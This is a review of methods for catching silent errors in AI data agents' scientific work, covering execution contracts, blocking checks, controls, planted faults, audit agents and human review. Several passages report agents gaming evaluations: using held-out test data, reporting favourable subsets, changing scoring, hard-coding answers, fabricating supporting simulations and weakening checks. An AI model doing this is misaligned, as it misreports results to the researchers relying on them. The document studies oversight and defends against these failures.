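*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* proposes a way to catch some errors that leave no conflict in the data. Before the agent runs a query, it writes an "execution contract" that lists the tables, join key, filters, grouping and formula it intends to use. Software then compares the query with the contract. For the protein sample, the contract could include multiplying by the dilution factor. Code that left out the multiplication would then fail the check, even if every column, unit and row count was correct.

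This kind of check can also expose a wrong computation that gives the right answer. If no sample on a plate is diluted, every dilution factor is 1, and code that ignores the factor still gives the correct concentrations. The error shows up only when the code runs on a diluted sample.

The paper reports a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions with three kinds of prompt. With each prompt, the model got 20 to 24 answers right, and 11 to 13 of those came from queries that failed the check. That is about half, but the numbers are small, and the checker also rejected some valid queries because they were written differently from the reference. Writing a contract first did not clearly improve the results.

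The test compared each query with a known correct one, which a laboratory would not have for a new question. In that case, software can compare the code only with the agent's own contract, which may contain the same mistakes.

A researcher can read a contract much faster than a long program, though, which may be the contract's main benefit. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an agent that subtracted a reconstruction of past weather from a model's future climate and reported the difference as climate change. Part of the difference was the model's bias. Both datasets were correct and followed the usual conventions, so no check of the files could have found the problem, and it was found only in review. A contract would have put the subtraction on one line, where a climate scientist could question it.

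### Asking the agent to look for problems

A cheaper approach is to ask the agent about the data's weaknesses. Chen and Arifuzzaman tested this in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, using data-preparation tasks with hidden problems such as incomplete coverage, mixed units or files that did not match their documentation. They added a planning stage before Claude Haiku 4.5 began work and a verification stage afterwards, with a chance to retry. The share of problems the agent mentioned rose from 74% to 90%, and its average task score from 0.71 to 0.90.

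One might expect the verification stage to deserve the credit, but it contributed little. Chen and Arifuzzaman divided the gain of 0.181 as follows:

| Source of the change | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Planning before the work | +0.103 |
| Accepting answers with a minor formatting fault | +0.087 |
| Verification and retry | +0.011 |
| Tasks that got worse | −0.019 |

The verifier read the submitted answer and the result of a format check but did not run tests on the data, which may explain why it found so little. Planning used few extra tokens (the units of text that models process), since the whole procedure used 0.37 million per task instead of 0.32 million. Two weaker models did not benefit.

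Without the extra stages, Haiku missed one of 19 unit problems but all 18 cases in which a file's format differed from its documentation. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 18 of 19. A laboratory would do better to check file formats with code than to rely on a model to detect the mismatch.

### Should a failed check warn, block or repair?

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested what agents do after a check has found a fault. Their agents counted records in a catalogue of 400, but the catalogue's server sometimes gave wrong counts, for example by ignoring a filter. The harness tested each count with a simple identity:

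(records that meet a condition) + (records that do not) = (all records)

Suppose the catalogue has 120 liver samples, 30 of them frozen. If the server ignores the word "frozen", it returns 120 as the number of frozen liver samples. The harness then queries the number of liver samples that are not frozen and gets 90. The two results should add up to the total of 120, but they add up to 210, so at least one of the counts must be wrong.

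| What the harness does after a failed check | Wrong answers, average of seven open-weight models | Wrong answers, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% |
| Warns, and the prompt permits "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% |
| Withholds the number | 1.7% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol acted on the warning, but most of the open-weight models still reported the suspect number. On tasks with no fault, warnings also lowered Sol's accuracy from 98.6% to 77.8%, whereas it reached 100% when the harness withheld counts that failed the check. Blocking is therefore more dependable than warning when the check is reliable.

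Blocking rarely led to the right answer. The open-weight models' correct answers on faulty counts fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the harness usually left them with nothing to report. In science, reporting no result is normally better than reporting a wrong number. Blocking helps more when the agent can still fix its request. On real research databases whose documentation misnamed one filter, the harness rejected the unknown name before the query ran, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%.

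Automatic repair is riskier. Dip and colleagues tried a version that recalculated failed counts by another method, and on six new kinds of fault it produced 49 wrong counts that it marked as verified. RADAR allows a repaired query only if it uses the same data sources as the original, and it keeps both versions.

### False alarms

A check that blocks sound work wastes time, and a repair prompted by a false alarm can spoil a correct step. Dip and colleagues let a check block a result only if they estimate its false-alarm rate at 1% or less. For a rule learned from examples, the estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of good examples it has held for. A range for the blank that has held for 30 plates has an estimated false-alarm rate of 1/32, or about 3%, so it should only warn. It would have to hold for 98 plates before it could block a result.

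The counting identity is exact, but it assumes that every record specifies whether the sample was frozen. If some records don't, the identity can fail because a database may leave them out of both counts.

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) measured how often a set of fixed rules rejected correct queries and how often they passed wrong answers, using synthetic business data. The rules checked whether a query had applied the required filters and dates and whether its result was empty or impossible. They rejected none of 140 correct queries, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed were wrong in one set of tasks, as were 8 of 24 in another. Good rules may seldom block correct work, but passing them is only modest evidence that an answer is right. *Fail Loudly* gives no false-alarm rate for RADAR, so it is unclear how often RADAR's rejections sent the agent away from a correct step.

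Some errors are a normal part of exploring a dataset. An agent may guess a column name, get an error message and use the right name on the next try. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) found that models trained to grade each step of an analysis often penalised these harmless guesses heavily, yet missed silent errors. A check should apply to the data that go into the result and leave the agent free to make mistakes while it explores.

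### Who should write the checks?

Agents nearly always test their own work, but their tests miss many errors. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, followed ten agents on general computing tasks. The agents detected 61% of their wrong solutions. When they reported an error, they were right 93% of the time, but when their tests found nothing, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. An error report is therefore worth acting on, but passing tests are much weaker evidence that the solution is correct. The agents repaired only about half of the errors they found.

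Whether a model writes tests before or after the code affects how many faults they catch. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had models write tests for faulty programs. The tests caught 25% of the faults when the model wrote them independently of the code, and 14% when it wrote them after the faulty code. Models tended to copy the program's mistake into the test.

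A written specification helps far more. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) compared tests for small Python functions. The tests caught 27 of 30 bugs when the model writing them had the full specification, and 2 when it only planned them by breaking the task into cases. In the main comparison, tests based on the specification never rejected a correct program, while tests written without it rejected 33% of correct programs, even though the prompt asked for unusual cases.

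These were short programming exercises, but the same approach suits a laboratory. Before the agent writes any analysis code, the researcher can write the rules: subtract the blank exactly once, multiply each sample by its own dilution factor, and report nothing outside the range of the standards. The agent can then turn them into tests. The agent may have no record that the plate reader has already subtracted the blank, so it can't be expected to come up with the first rule itself.

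The agent also shouldn't be able to weaken a check to pass it. *FlinkEval* (2026) describes software that generates and repairs test databases and rejects any repair that deletes a check or turns an error into a warning. A laboratory can get similar protection by keeping its checks in files that the agent can read but not change.

Checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. Wu found 67 checks that had run empty code for months and passed every time. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each check fails when it should. For the protein plate, a researcher could delete one dilution factor from a copy of the layout sheet and see whether the analysis stops.

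Wu also reviewed 15 incidents and found that the system's rules had prevented none of them, but that rules added afterwards would block 87% from happening again. This is one person's system, but it suggests that laboratories should add a check whenever someone finds a silent error.

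## How can a laboratory test a result that looks right?

A table can have the right columns, units and number of rows and still contain wrong concentrations. To check the concentrations, a laboratory can run the analysis on something whose answer it already knows, or change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect. Both methods long predate AI agents, and neither requires knowing how the agent reached its result.

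### A control sample on the protein plate

A control sample has a known answer, and the laboratory measures and analyses it like the unknown samples. Suppose a researcher adds a control with 500 micrograms of protein per millilitre to the plate, diluted tenfold like the other samples. Its well contains 50 micrograms per millilitre and reads 0.220, so a correct analysis gives

(0.220 − 0.020) / 0.0040 × 10 = 500.

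With an expected value of 500 and a tolerance of 15%, the control passes if its result is between 425 and 575. It therefore catches the error if the agent forgets the dilution, which gives 50, but not if the agent subtracts the blank twice, which gives 450.

A narrower tolerance would cause more false alarms. If good controls have a standard deviation of 5%, about one in 370 falls outside a 15% tolerance, but about one in 22 falls outside a 10% tolerance. Even the 10% tolerance would miss the double subtraction about half the time, because the faulty results would centre on 450, which is the limit.

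Adding a weaker control is a better solution. Double subtraction takes 5 micrograms per millilitre from every well, so a control of 100, which has only 10 in its well, comes out as 50, an error any sensible tolerance would catch. Plotting the controls from many plates also helps, since a long run of results near 450 would stand out even if each one passed.

A control must go through every step it is meant to test. For example, a control supplied ready to measure at 50 micrograms per millilitre has a dilution factor of 1, so its result is 50 whether or not the agent applies the factor. It would pass even if the agent omitted this step and made every other result on the plate ten times too low. The agent also shouldn't have access to the expected value, because it might adjust the analysis until the control matches. The laboratory can give the control an ordinary sample name and have a separate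 program compare its result with the expected value.

### Blanks, standards and small changes

A blank analysed as a sample should give a concentration of zero. If the agent subtracts the blank twice, the result is −5 micrograms per millilitre in the well, which is impossible. Code that replaces negative values with zero would hide this error.

A laboratory can use calibration standards to test the curve. The agent fits the curve without one of the standards, then calculates that standard's concentration as if it were unknown. A large error suggests that the curve has the wrong shape. Standards usually skip the dilution step, so this test doesn't show whether the agent handled dilution correctly.

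Other tests change a copy of the data and don't require a sample of known concentration. Raising a sample's reading by 0.040 should raise its result by 10 in the well, or 100 in the original sample. Changing the sample's dilution factor from 10 to 20 should double the result. If the result stays the same, the calculation isn't using the factor.

| Test | If the agent forgets the dilution | If it subtracts the blank twice |
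|---|---|---|
| Control of 500, diluted tenfold | Reports 50: caught | Reports 450: missed at 15% |
| Control of 100, diluted tenfold | Reports 10: caught | Reports 50: caught |
| Control of 50, undiluted | Reports 50: missed | Reports 45: missed at 15% |
| Blank analysed as a sample | Reports 0: missed | Reports a negative value: caught |
| Signal of 0.040 added to a reading | Rises by 10 instead of 100: caught | Rises by 100: missed |
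| Dilution factor doubled | No change: caught | Result doubles: missed |

A laboratory can test a database query in a similar way, by changing the value of a filter and checking whether the number of records changes. Dip and colleagues found that 11 of 15 public research databases could return a wrong result without an error when a request contained a plausible mistake. Their use of this test exposed 26 of 28 misnamed filters that the databases were ignoring.

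### Instrument code in a simulator

For code that controls an instrument, the known answer can be the series of movements it should cause. In *EnvTrace*, van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues (2025) tested such code on a simulated X-ray station. The simulator has the same EPICS channels as the real station and keeps track of each motor's position, so the control code runs on it unchanged. The team ran a reference program and a model's program, logged every change in the simulated devices, and compared the logs. For tasks without heating or cooling, the score was

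0.8 × (share of changes that match) + 0.2 × (timing score).

One task was to map a small area by measuring at *x* = 0, 0.15 and 0.3 mm and *y* = 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 mm. The open-weight model Athene-v2 wrote a program almost identical to the reference, but it used the command to move *by* a distance instead of the command to move *to* a position. All twelve measurements would have run, but the movements would have added up, leaving the sample 1.8 mm from its starting point in *x* and 3.6 mm in *y*, instead of 0.3 mm and 0.6 mm. The program scored 53%.

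A low score does not always mean an error. GPT-5 scored 65% on the same task for a zigzag path that covered the same grid with less movement. Two human scientists averaged 94% and 85% on the 20 more complex tasks, while the best of 31 models averaged 91%. Most of the missing points reflected ambiguous requests. The log is therefore more useful to a laboratory than the score, because a scientist can read where the motors would go. The team recommends using the simulator as a "pre-flight check" before an experiment, and can load the real station's latest settings into it.

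This simulator produces no detector images, so it cannot test the analysis that follows. A laboratory could test that part with synthetic data, such as a plate file calculated from chosen concentrations with random noise added. But if the synthetic data and the analysis share a wrong assumption, the test will not reveal it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an agent chose the strength of an effect by hand, simulated data with that effect, and used a score from those data to support its main claim.

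### Shuffled labels

Shuffling sample labels creates data with no effect to find. Suppose a plate has six treated and six untreated samples. If a program reassigns those labels at random, any link between treatment and protein concentration should disappear. An analysis that uses a 5% significance level should then report an effect in about five of every 100 shuffles. If it reports an effect in 30, it is producing too many false positives.

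In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to GPT-5.2-Codex, using 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each dataset, the researchers ran the agent 100 times on the real values and 100 times after shuffling every column separately.

Every run also included one of five changes that should not affect the answer. The researchers added irrelevant columns, made the column names anonymous, swapped the names, or began the question with a strong hint that the answer was yes or that it was no. They then applied two checks:

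- **The Yes check** tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50.
- **The Overlap check** compares the answers on real and shuffled data. If *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) are the two distributions of answers, the overlap is ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*. It is 0 if they are completely separate and 1 if they are identical, and the agent passes if it is below 0.2.

| Outcome | Datasets | Average answer on real data | Overlap |
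|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 5 | 53 to 94 | 0.00 to 0.10 |
| Passed only the Yes check | 1 | 56 | 0.28 |
| Failed both checks | 5 | 21 to 34 | 0.54 to 0.84 |

Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a yes was not well supported in six of the 11 datasets. In five of those, the agent's average answer was already no, which agrees with their conclusion. In the sixth, on whether schools with fewer students per teacher get better results, the agent leaned towards yes, but its answers varied widely and overlapped too much with those it gave on shuffled data.

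The agent answered yes at least once for every dataset, which is the more worrying finding for someone who runs an analysis only once. Some strong answers on shuffled data came from basic mistakes. The agent gave a score of 80 to the claim that having children reduces extramarital affairs, citing *p*-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of an effect. In other runs it tried several statistical models and relied on the one with the lowest *p*-value.

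An agent's estimate of a result's stability does not replace these checks. A second agent read each analysis and estimated how often a repeat would give a higher score. Its estimates correlated with the actual frequency at only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

The number of runs needed depends on how clear the answer is. For eight datasets, five to ten runs on the real data usually led to the same conclusion as all 100, but the two closest cases needed about 50 and 100. That many runs take a lot of computing for a routine result. The study used only one agent, which may have been trained on these published datasets.

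Shuffling the sample labels cannot catch an error that creates a real pattern in the data. If all the treated samples are on the left of the plate and the readings drift from left to right, the analysis will find a difference that disappears when the labels are shuffled, just as a true effect would. Shuffling would also miss a forgotten dilution that affects every sample equally.

### Held-out data and a separate scorer

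Measurements held out for a final test lose their value if the agent can see them. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents published prediction tasks from several sciences, with the original papers, code and data, and asked them to improve on the best published scores. In a pilot, the agents' results were seriously inflated or invalid on 5 of 12 tasks. The agents had reported scores for only a favourable part of the test data, used test data to choose their settings, changed the scoring method, or written the answers into the code.

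The researchers then gave the agent developing the method only training and validation data. Another agent ran the finished method on test data kept in a separate environment, and an audit agent looked for cheating. The audits flagged no runs across 20 benchmarks and four agents. On every benchmark, at least one agent still beat the published result, so the improvements did not depend on access to the test data.

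The separate scorer may not be the only reason the audits were clean. Zhong and colleagues had also fixed unclear scoring scripts and data splits, which had allowed some of the earlier behaviour, and the new instructions explicitly prohibited using test data. Still, a laboratory can easily use a separate scorer. For example, the agent that fits a calibration curve should not be able to open the file of control values used to judge the fit.

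Human researchers also misuse test data. In one of the benchmarks, on forest carbon, researchers originally used the test data to choose the final model. When the team used separate validation data instead, the error rose from 0.571 to 0.604, although the model also had 10% less training data.

A good score on held-out data can't rule out an error that affects all the data. If the agent subtracts the blank twice from both the training and test plates, its predictions may still match the test values closely. Zhong and colleagues also warn that an agent can improve a held-out score with a method that makes little scientific sense.

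### Conservation laws and a second method

A laboratory can test some results against a physical law even when it doesn't know the right answer. One of Zhong and colleagues' tasks was to predict the state of an electricity grid. Kirchhoff's laws require the flows into and out of each junction to balance, so a program can calculate the imbalance in a prediction. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the average imbalance from 0.39 to 0.14, partly by training the prediction model to minimise it. This is a legitimate use of physics, but it makes a small imbalance weaker evidence that the rest of the method is sound.

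A biochemist can check a protein measurement by splitting the sample into two parts and measuring both as well. If the original sample contains 1,000 micrograms and one part contains 600, the other should contain about 400, allowing for losses. This would catch a dilution factor missing from one of the measurements. It would not catch a tenfold factor missing from all three, because the results would be 100, 60 and 40, which still add up.

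A different measurement method could catch that error. Many proteins absorb ultraviolet light, so the researcher could estimate the concentration without the dye or its standard curve. If a second measurement is too expensive, somebody can reanalyse the data with different software. They should start from the raw readings and the layout sheet, because two analyses of the same exported file would both include any correction the plate reader had already made. Running the same agent again is a much weaker test, because it may repeat the same error.

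Two sound analyses can also disagree because the question leaves room for judgement. One of Rewolinski and colleagues' datasets came from a study in which 29 human teams examined whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. By the researchers' scoring, 76% of the teams' reports and 86% of the agent's runs supported this hypothesis. A disagreement is a reason to compare the methods step by step, but both analyses may be free of mistakes.

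### Planting faults

These tests help to show whether a particular result is right. To estimate how many errors its whole set of checks would catch, a laboratory can plant some on purpose:

1. Choose finished analyses whose results people have verified.
2. Put one fault in a copy of each, such as a missing dilution factor or two swapped samples, and keep some copies unchanged.
3. Run all the copies through the normal process without revealing which ones contain faults.
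4. Count the faults caught and the false alarms on the unchanged copies.

Faulty data used in a test should look normal. In Kraishan's tests, a corrupted result had the same type and shape as the real one, but a number had changed by 20% to 60%, a list had lost an item, or a field had a different value. Some faults never took effect, for example because the agent did not call the affected tool. Kraishan excluded those trials, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) pairs each faulty run with a clean run of the same task, which helps separate the effect of the fault from other errors.

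Suppose the checks catch 17 of 20 planted faults, a catch rate of 85%. With so few faults, the true rate is quite uncertain. A common 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* = 0.85, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96. It runs from 64% to 95%. Catching 170 of 200 would narrow it to between 79% and 89%.

A laboratory can also use the catch rate to estimate roughly how many errors remain. If the same checks find 34 real errors in a year, the total is about 34/0.85 = 40, so the checks probably missed about six. Over the confidence interval, the number missed ranges from about 2 to 19. This assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as the planted ones, which may well be wrong.

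A test needs unchanged data as well as faulty data, because a check that rejects everything would catch every fault. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used nine faulty batches and 15 unchanged ones in *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery*. Each batch contained results from programs that check crystal structures for errors. In some of the faulty batches, the researchers had given 20 bad structures the scores of good ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty batches caught and the share of sound batches accepted. Their agent, which had to investigate unusual counts after each step, scored 0.92. An agent with the same tools that chose for itself what to check scored 0.82, and a model with no tools missed almost all the faults. The test was easier than real work in one respect, because every faulty batch had at least one count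 outside the normal range.

Planted faults can test only for the kinds of error that somebody thought of. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a detector found all 32 planted failures with one model and all 21 with another. It also explains that this result was inevitable, because the faults removed exactly the tools that the detector's rules looked for.

Dip and colleagues' count check left only 1.7% of answers wrong on the kinds of fault it was designed for. After finalising the design, they wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, a much smaller reduction than on the original faults. All the remaining wrong answers came from two kinds of fault, one that the check never detected and one that it detected in only 15 of 36 tasks. A laboratory should therefore report a separate catch rate for each kind of fault,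 since an average can hide a kind that the check always misses.

It also helps if someone who did not write the checks plants the faults, and if some of the faults come from real incidents. Even then, the next error may be unlike any of the planted ones. In Wu's eight weeks of incident reports, the best way to detect silent failures was for a person to read the system's output.

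## What do human reviewers and AI auditors catch?

Automatic checks miss some errors, so a person still has to review an agent's work. A separate audit agent can help by reading the first agent's trace (the stored record of its messages, tool calls, code and outputs) and testing its claims. Two papers from November 2026 measured what people and agents catch, one by counting the errors in real X-ray experiments and the other by planting errors in finished research.

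### Fifty hours at an X-ray station

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes VISION-CC, a team of agents at the National Synchrotron Light Source II in New York state. One scientist worked with the team in three sessions totalling more than 50 hours. The main sample was a film of tiny semiconductor rods, which stand upright in some places and lie flat in others. The two orientations scatter X-rays differently, so measurements at many points produce a map of how the rods are packed.

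The Team Lead agent turned the scientist's aims into tasks for the other agents. The Operator ran the instrument, the Analyst extracted peaks from the scattering images, and the Writer drew live plots. The GP agent set up the Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model used to choose measurement positions in the Lightfall session. Once an experiment was running, ordinary programs repeated the cycle of choosing a position, measuring and analysing. The agents wrote and changed those programs but used established software for the scientific calculations.

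Setting up a basic autonomous experiment at this station used to take about six hours, typically with separate experts for measurement, analysis and optimisation. With VISION-CC, the scientist reached the first autonomous measurement in 113, 100 and 133 minutes across three sessions. Setting up the agents and their communication took 52 minutes in the first session and 16 in the third, but the third experiment needed a much more complex analysis, which used up the time saved. The six-hour figure is a rough estimate from past experience, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

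### Who caught the errors?

After the sessions, an audit agent went through every message and listed the corrections, meaning the points where somebody showed an earlier claim or action to be wrong. It then traced who introduced each error, who caught it and who fixed it.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Errors introduced by the scientist | 5 | 9 | 7 |
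| Errors introduced by the Team Lead | 53 | 73 | 64 |
| Errors introduced by the other agents | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| Errors of unknown origin | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Errors caught by the scientist | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| Errors caught by the Team Lead | 41 | 66 | 69 |
| Errors caught by the other agents | 29 | 82 | 48 |
| Corrections involving more than one participant | 61% | 68% | 59% |

The scientist caught 57 of the 392 errors, or about 15%, while writing less than 1% of the text. The agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors, which included a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. One participant introduced, caught and fixed the same error in only 7% to 13% of cases. Many errors were minor, and 32% to 41% of the corrections needed no change to code or settings because the error was only a mistaken statement.

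The agents usually found errors by reading code and logs, whereas the scientist often found them by looking at plots. In the third session, the smallest allowed step between measurement positions was supposed to be 0.01 mm, and the Team Lead confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw on the Writer's map that the positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting had never taken effect, and the GP agent had to correct the program. A simple automatic check might have missed this too, because points 0.05 mm apart satisfy a 0.01 mm minimum.

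The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the upright rods, although the aim was to study the flat ones, and that the software had fitted orientations where there was no valid peak. Both errors produced normal-looking output, and the scientist had to know what the experiment was for to recognise them.

In the second session, the scientist's share of the catches fell to 9% and the other agents' share rose to 51%. The Team Lead's context window in that session was a fifth of the usual size, and the harness compressed its history 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. The other agents often had to correct what the Team Lead said about their programs. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the smaller window may explain the difference.

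These numbers come from one scientist at one station, and language models assigned most of the labels. A person checked 21 of the correction histories and agreed with 18. Two models from another company confirmed 84% and 79% of the full set. Counting only the histories that both models accepted barely changes the share involving more than one participant (58% to 70%). Labels that depend more on judgement are less reliable. In a sample of ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, the audit classed 90% of the messages as involving interpretation or judgement, while two human annotators classed 65% and 49% that way.

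The audit also can't count errors that nobody caught. The scientist caught 15% of the known errors but may have caught a much smaller share of all errors. Estimating that share requires a test in which the number of errors is known in advance.

### Planted errors in a research record

In their paper *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted silent errors. DiscoveryAgent is a system for computational research in which agents test one hypothesis per round and a scientist can choose the next. After every query, the software saves a checkpoint containing the agents' conversations and results, and it keeps each version of the code. An audit agent, which can run in read-only mode, can search all of these records.

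The team took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. Some alterations inflated a number, while others removed a caveat or described a validation that had never happened. The audit agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and an error counted as caught only if the agent chose "misrepresented".

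The F1 score combines precision *P*, the share of flagged claims that really were altered, with recall *R*, the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The audit agent's F1 was 0.965 when it had the structured trace and 0.268 when it had only the report. If 25 claims are altered, an auditor that catches 24 of them with one false alarm has an F1 of 0.96, since *P* and *R* are both 0.96. An auditor that catches only 4, also with one false alarm, has an F1 of about 0.27.

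The auditor's low score means it must have left most of the altered claims unflagged, since flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67. That doesn't mean it accepted the altered claims as true. "Uncertain" is a sensible verdict when there is no evidence to check a number against, but it earned no credit. The result fits Luo and colleagues' finding that a model did little better than guessing when it looked for faults in a paper without access to the logs and code.

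A trace also has to be easy to search. Auditors scored lower on the traces of two other research systems. In one, only three of six auditors noticed that the altered report gave data coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Checking the figure meant following a pointer from the summary to another file. In the other, the altered report left out a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission, although the evidence was in the trace, spread across separate experiments. The planted errors differed between systems, but the systems ranked in the same order after the team adjusted for the errors' difficulty.

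### Eight human reviewers

Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help human reviewers. They generated a paper from one of the system's runs on predicting the effects of protein mutations and planted 36 errors in it, after discarding the easy ones. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review the paper. Four, chosen at random, had the paper and the code but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

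| | Paper and code | Paper, code, checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Share of reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The paper describes this as 14 times as many valid errors, but the ratio is very uncertain because each group had only four people. The group that averaged 0.25 found one planted error in total, and if it had found two, the ratio would have been seven. Only one group had an AI assistant, and it also had a fuller record, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Even with an audit agent, the average reviewer found only about a tenth of the planted errors in the hour.

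Most importantly, the planted errors were mismatches between the paper and the record of the work, and bad science doesn't always leave one. If an agent forgets a dilution factor and accurately reports the wrong concentration it calculated, an auditor that compares the report with the record will find the claim supported.

An audit agent can help expose bad science if somebody asks about the method. In a study of immune-system genes, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all those starting with "CD" became one family. Those letters do not indicate common ancestry, and a later audit found the mistake, which had undermined that round's conclusion. In another case, an audit agent traced stored predictions to a download of held-out test data and identified the round in which the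 download had happened. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the download and reran the work.

Auditors also raise false alarms. In the human study, the audit agent withdrew a claim of statistical error after one reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a project whose organisers had to retract a claim that a published result was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. It also reports that an AI auditor's conclusions can vary when the audit is repeated. Auditors should therefore cite the file and line that support each finding, so that a person can check it before anyone changes the analysis.

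### Do scientists rely too much on AI?

Scientists reviewing an AI agent's laboratory analysis may over-rely on it, meaning they accept output they should have questioned. There is little controlled evidence on such reviews. The closest large trial, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team spent up to seven hours reproducing a published social science result and looking for errors in its code or data. Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT freely. AI-led teams passed the files to ChatGPT and followed its guidance without reading the article, data or code themselves.

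| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the result | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the study's claims) as the teams without AI, even though they had the same materials and reproduced the results about as often. The difference in minor errors was not statistically significant.

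Over-reliance could explain this, but the trial did not measure it directly. Among the AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT more tended to find more errors, which is the opposite of what one would expect if heavy use made people careless, though that comparison was not statistically significant either. The models dated from 2024, and coding agents have since become much better at reproducing results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers and describes them as starting to be reliable at running established analyses. The 37% figure is therefore out of date. It is harder to say whether better models would make people more or less careful.

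Different tasks may explain why the trial seems to contradict the DiscoveryAgent study, in which reviewers with AI found far more errors. DiscoveryAgent's reviewers mostly had to find places where a paper disagreed with a large record, a search problem that suits an AI. The social science teams in the trial had to recognise errors such as wrongly merged datasets or badly defined variables, which depends more on understanding the study. The trial, with 103 teams, is also much stronger evidence than the DiscoveryAgent study, with eight people. Together they suggest using an audit agent to find the evidence for a claim, and having a scientist read the main parts of the analysis without relying on the agent's summary.

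*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how users check a web agent's account of its own work. In one case, the log recorded three items added to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. As with the 0.01 mm step, the record of the action looked correct and only the outcome showed the error.

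Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Of the three summaries tested, participants found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The researchers then built a display that showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The groups were small and the tasks everyday, but a tidy account of an analysis could plausibly mislead a scientist in the same way.

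Asking reviewers to think about assumptions may help a little. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people prompted to do this were the most accurate at judging whether an AI's plan and draft contained errors, but their lead over people given no prompt was not statistically significant.

### Approve every step, or review at set points?

Requiring human approval for every step lets a reviewer stop an error before later steps build on it, but the reviewer has to understand each step to judge it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this requires keeping the agent's goal, plan, current state and earlier actions in mind, often with an interface that doesn't help. The agents and the scientist in the VISION-CC sessions produced 1.9 to 2.6 million tokens of messages per session, far more than anyone could read while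 running an experiment.

Many requests for approval are also trivial. The VISION-CC Operator asked permission even to make a small change to a sample's name. People who see enough of these prompts start to approve them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do. A request to run a Python script has this problem, because the script's name doesn't show what analysis is inside it.

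Leaving all review to the end also means rerunning more steps when the agent makes an early mistake. Suppose an analysis has twelve steps of five minutes each, and the agent makes a mistake in step 2. If the researcher finds it at the end, steps 2 to 12 have to run again, which takes 55 minutes. Finding it after step 4 would reduce that to 15 minutes.

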